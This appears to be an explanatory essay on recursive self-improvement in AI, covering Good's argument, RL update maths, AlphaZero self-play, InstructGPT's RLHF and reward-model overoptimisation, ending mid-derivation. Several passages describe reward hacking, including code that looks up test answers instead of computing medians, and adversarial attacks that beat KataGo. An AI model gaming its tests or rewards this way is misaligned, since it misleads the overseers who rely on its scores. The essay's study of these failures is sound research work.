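# Recursive self-improvement in AI: the loop of output, feedback and learning

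## What recursive self-improvement means for a system that learns

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which in turn help to make better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine cleverer than any person could design machines cleverer than itself. For decades afterwards, the people who discussed the idea were mostly philosophers and futurists. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models, were using the term for their own work. In today's systems, the process is mostly a loop of attempts, scores and training, which is easiest to see on a small task.

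### One trip round the loop

A language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, is asked to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. It writes a few lines of code that sort the list and return the middle element. A separate program then runs this code on five test lists. The code gives the right answer for lists of three, five and seven numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3 instead of 2.5, the average of the two middle numbers, so the attempt fails. A training program turns the failure into a score, uses the score to alter the model slightly, and gives the model the same task or a similar one.

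In one pass through the improvement loop, a system receives a task, produces an output, gets feedback and learns from it. The time this takes is the cycle time. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (Borovykh, 2026) describes the same sequence and compares it to how one would hope a person gets better at something.

The learning happens in the model's weights, the numbers (billions in a large model) that a neural network uses to turn an input into an output. They start out random, and a first phase called pretraining determines most of their values. The training program feeds the network trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and after each one adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Formally, it maximises the sum of log p(next token | all the tokens before it). The resulting base model can continue a recipe or a half-finished program,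 but it has not yet been trained to carry out tasks that someone sets.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works from scores where pretraining works from examples. The model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy because it acts as a rule for choosing outputs, produces an answer *y* to a task *x*. Something scores the answer, and the score is the reward, *r*. A simple form of the method then changes the weights θ by

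Δθ = η · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to that answer, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to raise it. The step size η is a small number, and *b* is a baseline, often the average reward over several attempts at the same task. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the median function and two of them pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it leaves +0.75 for each passing attempt, which becomes more likely, and −0.25 for each failing one, which becomes less likely.

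If all eight fail, every r − b is zero and the model learns nothing. RL can make success frequent only after pretraining has produced a model that sometimes succeeds, which is why RL on language models had to wait for good base models. As Borovykh points out, a network that emitted tokens at random would in practice never produce a correct program, so it would never earn a reward to learn from.

The five tests in the example are a verifier, an automatic check of an output. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word more strictly. It calls anything that turns an output into a signal of quality an evaluator, and keeps "verifier" for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness. A formal proof checker has that guarantee, but the five tests don't, because they check only five lists. A function that stored the five expected results and looked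 them up would pass every test without computing any medians. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score on the feedback without achieving what the feedback was meant to measure.

Many tasks have no such program to check them. People can instead score the outputs, or a reward model can, which is a second model trained to predict the score that the real source of feedback would give. In chemistry or materials science, the feedback may have to come from an experiment. Chen and colleagues treat every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. They rank proof checkers highest among these signals and a model's unaided opinion of its own work lowest. The gains that researchers have demonstrated follow roughly the same order, though the survey covers only published papers and so misses much of what the leading companies do. This pattern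 is expected because a loop can't reliably correct mistakes that don't affect its feedback.

### From Good's argument to trained networks

Good's original argument is short and needs none of this machinery. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Many quotations omit this condition, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes it.

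"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the fact that a machine can design a better one does not settle how much better it will be or how long the next step will take. Suppose one machine is 10 percent better than its predecessor, the next is 5 percent better than that, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines would keep improving forever, but the total improvement would only approach about 21 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that an explosion may not follow if new ideas get harder to find or another necessary input runs short.

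In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the premise missing from Good's argument, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes this premise in a survey of the field's vocabulary. Good's conclusion looks much stronger with it, because without it, or something like it, systems may improve without an intelligence explosion. Determining whether the premise holds requires measurement and growth equations, since it doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence.

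Much of the early writing pictured a program that inspects and rewrites itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the term RSI, called this a seed AI, a system designed from the start to understand and modify its own workings. On this view, systems without such a design would struggle to improve themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this thinking took place, still gives neural networks as an example. That example is now dated, because the systems that do some of the work of AI research are neural networks. Good came closer in 1965, when he guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

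A trained network is hard for anyone to edit directly, including the network itself. The code that defines it is fairly short, and its abilities are stored in the weights, where no single number corresponds to a skill such as handling lists of even length. Adding a skill by changing weights by hand is close to hopeless, so developers instead train the model with more tasks, sharper feedback or a better training method. An AI system that improves AI therefore does much the same work as a human researcher. It writes tasks, filters data, builds tests, edits the training code, tries other network designs and looks at the results. The older view was right that such a system edits code, but it mostly edits the code that trains or surrounds the model.

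The process is slower than Good's argument suggests, because nobody knows whether a change has helped until someone has trained a model with it, or at least run a trial, and measured the outcome. It is also unclear what "self" refers to, since the successor is usually a new set of weights, trained partly on material from its predecessor, and producing it also takes engineers, chips and purchased data. In the critical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is and suggests that where one draws its boundary affects what one can expect the system to do. In most present-day cases, what improves itself is probably a laboratory, including both its people and its models.

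### Revising an answer, improving a model, improving the improver

"Self-improvement" covers changes of very different reach. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey from November 2026, write them all with one formula:

X(k+1) = I(k)(X(k); Φ(k))

X is the thing being revised and *k* is its version number, so X(k) is the current version and X(k+1) is the next. Φ (the Greek letter phi) stands for feedback on the current version, such as test results, error messages and people's ratings. I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. It uses the current version and the feedback to produce the next version. The kind of improvement this describes depends on what X stands for.

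Let X be the median function. The model receives the error message, rewrites its code to average the two middle numbers, and the tests pass. The answer has improved but the model hasn't changed, so it may well make the same mistake if given the same task tomorrow without the message. Even this modest improvement depends heavily on Φ. Chen and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which language models, without outside feedback, largely failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. Chen and colleagues also describe a study of literary translation, with nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Gains in faithfulness to the original were smaller and less consistent.

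When the system that improves is the model itself, training on thousands of small programs changes its weights, and it brings the skill to the next task. A change can also last outside the weights. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in steps and uses tools. The instructions, memory, tools and control code around the model are called its harness. By Liu and colleagues' criterion, a note saved in that memory ("for lists of even length, average the two middle values") is also a lasting improvement if later runs use it. Borovykh compares this to a new analyst who arrives with an empty notebook and fills it on the job. In Borovykh's trials on more complex tasks, however, the notes did not reliably get better, and the model failed to make proper use of what had happened before.

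Now let X be the improver itself, so that the formula reads I(k+1) = I(k)(I(k); Φ(k)). The improver now changes how changes are made: which tasks to train on, how to pick among candidate edits, and when to accept one. This makes the improvement recursive, whereas a fixed improver repeats the same procedure however good the models it produces. LessWrong illustrates the difference with human history. People have passed on knowledge and tools for some fifty thousand years, and each generation has started from a better position than the last, but always with the same kind of brain. On that account, this is self-improvement but not recursive self-improvement.

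The same entry says that repeated self-improvement produces linear gains, while recursive self-improvement produces exponential ones. This distinction seems too neat, because a fixed procedure can deliver growing gains for a while, and a procedure that improves itself can hit diminishing returns. Researchers can test whether a revised improver is better than the original by starting both from the same system, giving them the same budget, and seeing which one improves the system more.

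Liu and colleagues report two such tests. The first used MetaRSI-v1, a system that can revise its own policies for updating data, harness and model. With the revised improver, it gained 7.2 points in its second round, against 4.9 without the revision, and 26.2 points over five rounds, against 20.7. But the gains shrank with each further round in both cases, and the matched budget doesn't include the resources used to revise the improver. The second test compared the original improver in a system called AIDE² with a research agent that the system had discovered. Both scored about 0.78 after three runs of 50 steps each, so the result is inconclusive. The MetaRSI-v1 result is some evidence, from one setting, that an AI system can improve an improver, but it is no evidence that the process keeps accelerating.

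With language models, the model and the improver are also less separate than they look in the notation. If a model writes the training code and chooses the data, it is part of I as well as part of X, and a better model may then be a better improver even if no one set out to build one. Much of the excitement about RSI rests on this overlap. But Liu and colleagues stress that a system can inherit more skill at its tasks without inheriting more skill at producing further gains. For example, a model that has learned to write faultless median functions may be no better than before at deciding which experiment to run next.

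### Three uses of one term

People who use the term RSI give quite different answers about how much of this has to happen before the term applies. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted these answers in a 2026 note on the economics paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

The loosest use of the term RSI covers any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. METR attributes this use to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and LessWrong. (The last is debatable, as the forum's encyclopedia entry requires an improvement in the ability to improve.) Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, uses the term in much the same way, for AI systems that help train their successors. RSI in this sense already exists. The definition is weak because it excludes so little. Most technologies feed back into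 their own production somewhere, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, and AI has done so for a long time.

A stricter use of the term requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. METR cites Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, as an example of this use. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert sets three conditions: models keep producing further models in a closed loop, each generation brings larger gains than the one before, and no friction builds up to slow progress. He doubts that all three will hold and expects lossy self-improvement instead, in which models are central to AI development but some of the gains are lost at each step. For instance, ten thousand similar agents will mostly come up with the same ideas.

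The remaining use of the term is about who does the work. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use RSI to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. They wrote that this had not yet happened and was not inevitable. Clark sometimes sets a lower bar. Cunningham quotes a newsletter from the same month in which Clark calls the autonomous successor the "maximalist" version and also describes a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of the AI laboratories.

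Autonomy and acceleration can occur separately. A fully autonomous system might improve slowly if each successor took a year of computing to train, while progress might speed up dramatically at a laboratory where people still chose all the research questions. Saying that RSI "has begun" therefore means little unless the speaker specifies which is meant. Cunningham and colleagues stopped using RSI as a technical term for this reason. They ask instead whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of training chips stayed constant. In September 2026, they tentatively concluded that the feedback is not yet that strong, though it seems to be getting stronger.

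### What a take-off would need

Borovykh proposes an explanation for why some RSI loops run for a long time and others stall after a few rounds, which a definition of RSI does not explain. The explanation can be checked against actual systems. In this account, a loop needs automated feedback, fast generation and learning, and wide exploration to take off, meaning to produce a large gain in what models can do.

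Feedback has to be automatic because otherwise the loop can run no faster than people can label its outputs. Generating outputs and learning from them have to be fast because the model learns only a little from each pass through the loop. Exploration has to be wide because a system that tries only variations on what already works will not find anything else.

Borovykh's essay treats exploration mainly as the reason for wanting speed, but it should be considered separately. A fast system can still be narrow, producing a million median functions that differ only in their variable names. Salvaggio has a related worry that groups of AI agents tend to converge on the same tasks and ideas because they are usually copies of one trained model.

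As of June 2026, Borovykh saw the loop working in mathematics, programming, formal proofs and agents that act in software environments, where reliable verifiers exist. It had limited success in law, medicine and marketing, where several answers may be good and no program can tell which. Even the automatic checks nearly always depended on a person who had written the tests or the answer key, or on a stronger model that had itself learned from people. For Borovykh, the open question was how far skills from the checkable tasks carry over to the rest.

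The thesis also sets no condition on whatever does the improving. Borovykh counts the game-playing program AlphaZero as proof that RSI can work, although its designers fixed the training method in advance and the program never changed it. A system could therefore meet all three requirements and become better than any human at its task, yet not help build the next system.

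## AlphaZero: the rules of the game supply the feedback

AlphaZero came out of a series of programs that DeepMind, Google's AI company, built to play the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. One of these programs, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It had learned first from human experts' games and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started with random weights and the rules of Go (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). AlphaZero followed two months later and used nearly the same method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

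### How the search teaches the network

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is a probability *p* for each possible move, a quick guess at what to play. The other is a number *v* that estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, a method with the name Monte Carlo tree search. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of

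Q + k · p · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through this move, and N is their number. The total counts visits to all the moves in the position, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. At first the second term dominates, so the search tries the moves that the network favours. The term shrinks as N grows, and after that the search keeps choosing a move only if its results are good. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes this *v* in the averages for the moves that led there.

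Suppose there are three possible moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search finds that the first move loses a group of stones a few turns later. Of its 1,600 simulations, 320 go to the first move, 1,120 to the second and 160 to the third. Dividing by 1,600 gives the search's own probabilities, π = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). (Here π stands for the output of the search, not for the policy as in the previous section.) These probabilities are better than the network's, and the search computed them using only the network and the rules.

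Training then moves the network towards the search's probabilities and towards the actual result of the game. It does so by reducing this loss, a number that measures how wrong the network was:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result *v* with the actual result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. AlphaZero also uses 0 for a draw. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, this term is 0.64. The second term is a sum over all moves *a* and is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. In the example it is about 1.18, and it would fall to 0.80 if the two sets of probabilities matched. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights θ, multiplied by a small constant *c*, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. It keeps the weights small so that the network is less likely to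 memorise particular games.

The updated network then guides the next searches, which makes them stronger, and their moves become the next training targets. The network plays much better with search than without it. After 40 days of training, its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it just played its most probable move. On this scale, a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75 percent of the time.

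This also explains how the program could start from random play. A game of Go always has a winner, even between two very weak players, so every game gives the program something to learn from, whereas a language model that fails all eight attempts at a task gets nothing. The search also supplies a target for every move, so the program learns far more from a game than who won.

### Millions of games

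The table lists the training runs and matches from the AlphaGo Zero paper and the first AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

| Program and game | Self-play games | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
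| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that judged positions by rules people had written and tuned. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Its loss to Zero suggests that human examples can limit a player, though Master's handcrafted features may also have contributed. Silver and colleagues ran a better test by training a network of the same design as Zero's on human games alone. It predicted professionals' moves better than Zero did, but Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of its own training.

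The training times were short because AlphaZero used so much hardware. It generated games on 5,000 of Google's TPU chips and trained the network on 64 newer ones. In chess, it finished roughly 1,360 games per second, and a single chip would have needed about five years to play all the chess training games. Playing took much less hardware than training, and the AlphaGo Zero that won 100–0 ran on one machine with four TPUs.

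*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the AlphaZero paper, reports a more demanding chess match. AlphaZero and Stockfish each had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, compared with one minute per move in the first match. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, although Stockfish examined a thousand times as many positions per second. Go training took 13 days in this version, with 16 chips training the network instead of 64, so the figure of 34 hours reflects the hardware as much as the method.

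AlphaZero met all three of Borovykh's requirements for a take-off. The feedback was automatic because the rules determine the score of any finished game. Winning was the real goal rather than a proxy for it, which left little room for reward hacking. The loop was fast because each chess move in training took about 40 milliseconds and thousands of games ran at once. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win more than 55 percent of a 400-game test before it could generate training games. AlphaZero removed this delay by continually updating one network and always playing with the latest weights.

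Exploration came partly from deliberate randomness. In AlphaGo Zero's training games, random noise made up a quarter of the starting probabilities at the root of each search, so that any legal move might be tried. Exploration also came from self-play, which always provides an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who only plays a champion loses every game and learns little about which moves were better. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and later preferred previously unknown variations. It understood "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

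### The player improved, but the training method did not

In Liu and colleagues' notation, X was the network, and the improver I included the search, the self-play and the training rule. Part of this improver got better during training, because the search used the latest network and so produced better targets. But the loss function, the network's design and the procedure for learning from games stayed as people had set them.

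In one small exception, DeepMind used the network from the 3-day run to retune AlphaGo Zero's search settings with an automatic optimiser before the 40-day run. One generation therefore helped to set up the next, though people had decided which settings to tune and how. People also decided on the larger changes between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, such as dropping the 55 percent test. I think AlphaZero is a powerful improvement loop, but it is weak evidence for a process that speeds itself up. Self-improvement in Go and chess also cannot go beyond perfect play.

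### Weak opponents that beat superhuman programs

A program that trains by self-play meets only the positions that its own style of play leads to. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this training can miss. Its target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues held KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

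The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. A hand-written rule against premature passing stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained a second adversary against the patched program. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won 97 percent of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo using 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. Training the second adversary took 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

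More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72 percent of 50 games with ten million simulations per move, which would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied its games and then used the same trick without a computer's help, winning more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. A person can therefore learn the pattern from a few examples, although millions of games of self-play had not taught it to KataGo. KataGo is not identical to AlphaZero, but Wang and colleagues also cite an attack by other researchers on a replica of AlphaZero. That attack won 65 percent of games when the replica used 800 simulations per move.

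KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against the defended program at 4,096 simulations. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. A new ring attack won 56 percent of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even at 65,536 simulations per move. A different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, won 91 percent against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations.

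The second defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 42 percent of games to the last one at 65,536 simulations. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute, won 81 percent of games at 512 simulations but only 4 percent at 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks harder but did not remove the vulnerability.

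The remaining defence was to replace KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a transformer, the type used in language models. The new program played at the level of top humans but still lost 78 percent of games to an adversary adapted to it, so the original network design is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that only plays equally strong opponents that reason the same way may develop habits that those games don't test. They couldn't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks. Training against a varied population of opponents may work better, but they did not try it.

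I find the self-play explanation plausible, and it affects what "wide exploration" should mean. KataGo had plenty of games but lacked opponents who would play badly in the particular way that exposed its mistake, and more self-play was not a reliable way to meet them.

### Why language needed something else

AlphaZero's search relies on conditions that ordinary language tasks lack. A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, and the rules determine what position follows and who has won at the end. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each step, too many for it to start from random output as AlphaZero did, and no rule determines whether a piece of legal advice is good. Language tasks also have no obvious opponent. Two copies of a model can debate a question, but something still has to judge the debate. In later work on self-play with language models, such as Absolute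 Zero, the model writes its own tasks.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, thinks the field gave up too much when it turned to human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, acknowledge that game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems in the real world. They argue that training on human text gave models much greater breadth but took away the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. If an expert judges an answer before anyone has tried it, the system can't learn strategies that the expert fails to appreciate.

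"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes "grounded" rewards, which come from an action's consequences. A health assistant might learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. The paper's best existing example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, which supplies feedback much as the rules of Go do.

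The health assistant is a harder case because a single measurement poorly captures what a user wants. Silver and Sutton accept that optimising one signal doesn't look like a way to build an assistant that people can steer. They suggest a separate neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit the user's goal, and adjusts when the user reports being satisfied or dissatisfied. This may well need less human feedback than rating every answer, but it still depends on human judgement. The essay also doesn't resolve the problem of speed. AlphaZero finished over a thousand chess games per second, while a change in someone's fitness takes weeks to measure. A simulator would be faster, but the system would also learn the simulator's errors.

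Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to pursue this approach at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the investors Huang and Lin say the company plans to build a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience, with no pretraining. This is more radical than preferring RL, since developers of language models now use RL too, on top of pretraining.

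Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). The six cofounders who had joined by September include Junhyuk Oh, who runs the company's work on reinforcement learning (RL). In 2025, Oh was part of a team that used AI to discover new RL algorithms, a part of the loop that people designed for AlphaZero. None of this shows whether a system can acquire broad abilities without starting from human text.

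## InstructGPT: people supply the feedback

No rule determines whether a summary is clear or a letter is polite, so OpenAI got feedback on such tasks from people. In 2022 it trained GPT-3, a family of base models with up to 175 billion weights, to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) named the resulting models InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), began with work on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI used much the same process to train ChatGPT later that year.

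### Demonstrations, rankings and rewards

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts (the text a user sends to a model). They had made up most of these prompts themselves, because OpenAI's customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions at the time. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on the answers in the same way as in pretraining.

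Writing a good answer usually takes longer than recognising one. In the next step, the contractors therefore ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one prompt could supply many comparisons. From these, a reward model with 6 billion weights learned to turn a prompt *x* and an answer *y* into a number r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for predicting the winner of a comparison, links the numbers to people's choices:

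P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of winning. Elo ratings rest on the same idea. Training reduces

loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

averaged over the pairs. If the contractor did prefer A, the loss on this pair is 0.31. If the contractor preferred B, it is 1.31, and training pulls the two scores towards each other.

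Reinforcement learning came last and needed no new labels. The policy answered prompts from a separate set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and training raised the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the model after training on the demonstrations. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting away from π₀. If the policy becomes 1,000 times as likely as π₀ to give an answer, the logarithm is 6.9, and with OpenAI's β of 0.02 the answer loses 0.14 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of answer that the reward model has seen. RL also made the models worse at some standard tests, such as translation from French, and OpenAI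 reversed much of this decline by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RL step.

The contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences. For the largest model, the RL stage took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

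The comparison measures which answers people prefer, not how much a model knows. GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, so it often made poor use of what it had learned in pretraining. On a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models did better than their GPT-3 counterparts. Feedback from 40 people probably brought out existing abilities more than it added new ones.

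### Judging half a million answers

InstructGPT went round this loop roughly once. People could have ranked the improved model's answers, trained a new reward model on the rankings and repeated the process, but most of OpenAI's comparisons were of answers from models that had not yet been through RL. Further rounds would have run into the human bottleneck that Borovykh describes in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, which consists of several limits that money can relieve to different degrees.

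An RL run with 1,000 updates, 64 prompts per update and 8 answers per prompt produces 512,000 answers. If people judged every answer at two minutes each, the work would take about 17,000 hours, or 8.5 person-years of 2,000 hours, and a team of 40 would need about eleven weeks. At an hour each, it would take 256 person-years, and the same team would need more than six years.

Judging professional work can take an expert about an hour. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on tasks from many occupations, experts took over an hour on average to compare the results for one task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced programmers reviewed code that ChatGPT had written, and the median review took about fifty minutes.

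Hiring more people would get more outputs judged, but it wouldn't remove the delay. Even if 512 judges worked at the same time, each update would wait an hour for its scores, so 1,000 updates would take 1,000 hours, or six weeks around the clock. Real projects are even slower, because someone has to recruit the judges, write their instructions and answer their questions. McAleese and colleagues collected comparisons for several months, over many versions of their model.

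Human feedback is also expensive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports paying evaluators up to $3 for a judgement with a three-minute limit. At that price, 512,000 judgements would cost $1.5 million. Hour-long judgements by experts, at an assumed $100 an hour, would cost $51 million. To save money, InstructGPT usually had only one contractor label each comparison, although any two contractors agreed just 73 percent of the time. GDPval's experts agreed 71 percent of the time, so expertise doesn't remove the noise. Collecting several opinions on each answer would reduce it, but would cost several times as much.

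### One reward model, many answers

A reward model replaces most of this labour. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts and then scored 256,000 answers in each training run, for models of three sizes, without anyone reading them. It can score new answers because they share features with the ranked ones. If contractors regularly mark down replies that ignore a word limit, the reward model can give low scores to such replies, even on prompts that nobody has labelled. In a test with contractors whose rankings it had not trained on, this kind of reward model predicted their choices 69.6 percent of the time, which is close to how often the contractors agreed with each other.

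But such a figure describes ordinary answers, whereas RL searches for the highest-scoring ones. Some of these score highly only because of errors in the reward model. The reward model is in a similar position to KataGo when an adversary could train against its fixed network. InstructGPT shows a mild version of this problem. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to reward them too broadly. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, its answer began with the claim that nobody could predict this accurately.

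Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the failure develops. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of the human judge and treated its scores as the true or "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold reward R.

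They did this in two ways. One was RL. The other, best-of-n sampling, draws *n* answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the imitation scores highest. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β (unrelated to the β in the drift penalty) describes how strongly the imitation's errors reduce the gold reward. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried, brings d to about 3.2 and the gold reward down to 0.66. The imitation's own score keeps rising, so a developer who can see only that score would think the answers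 were still getting better. The RL curve also peaks, at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Larger reward models had a smaller β for both best-of-n and RL, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The drift penalty gave no better gold reward than stopping training earlier would have, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Doing without a separate reward model does not help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the RL curve to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge.

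Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to noise. If scores are partly luck, the top-scoring answers will on average have scored too high. This simple kind of noise would only slow the gains, however, and they attribute the downturn mostly to answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if the longer answer was better in every labelled pair, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

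### Why the labels go out of date

The policy's answers move away from the labelled ones because training is working, so the remedy is to label the new answers. Gao and colleagues estimate what this is worth for RL. Suppose people supply fresh labels for *k* rounds, and the policy drifts a distance d/k in each. Adding up *k* contributions of (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

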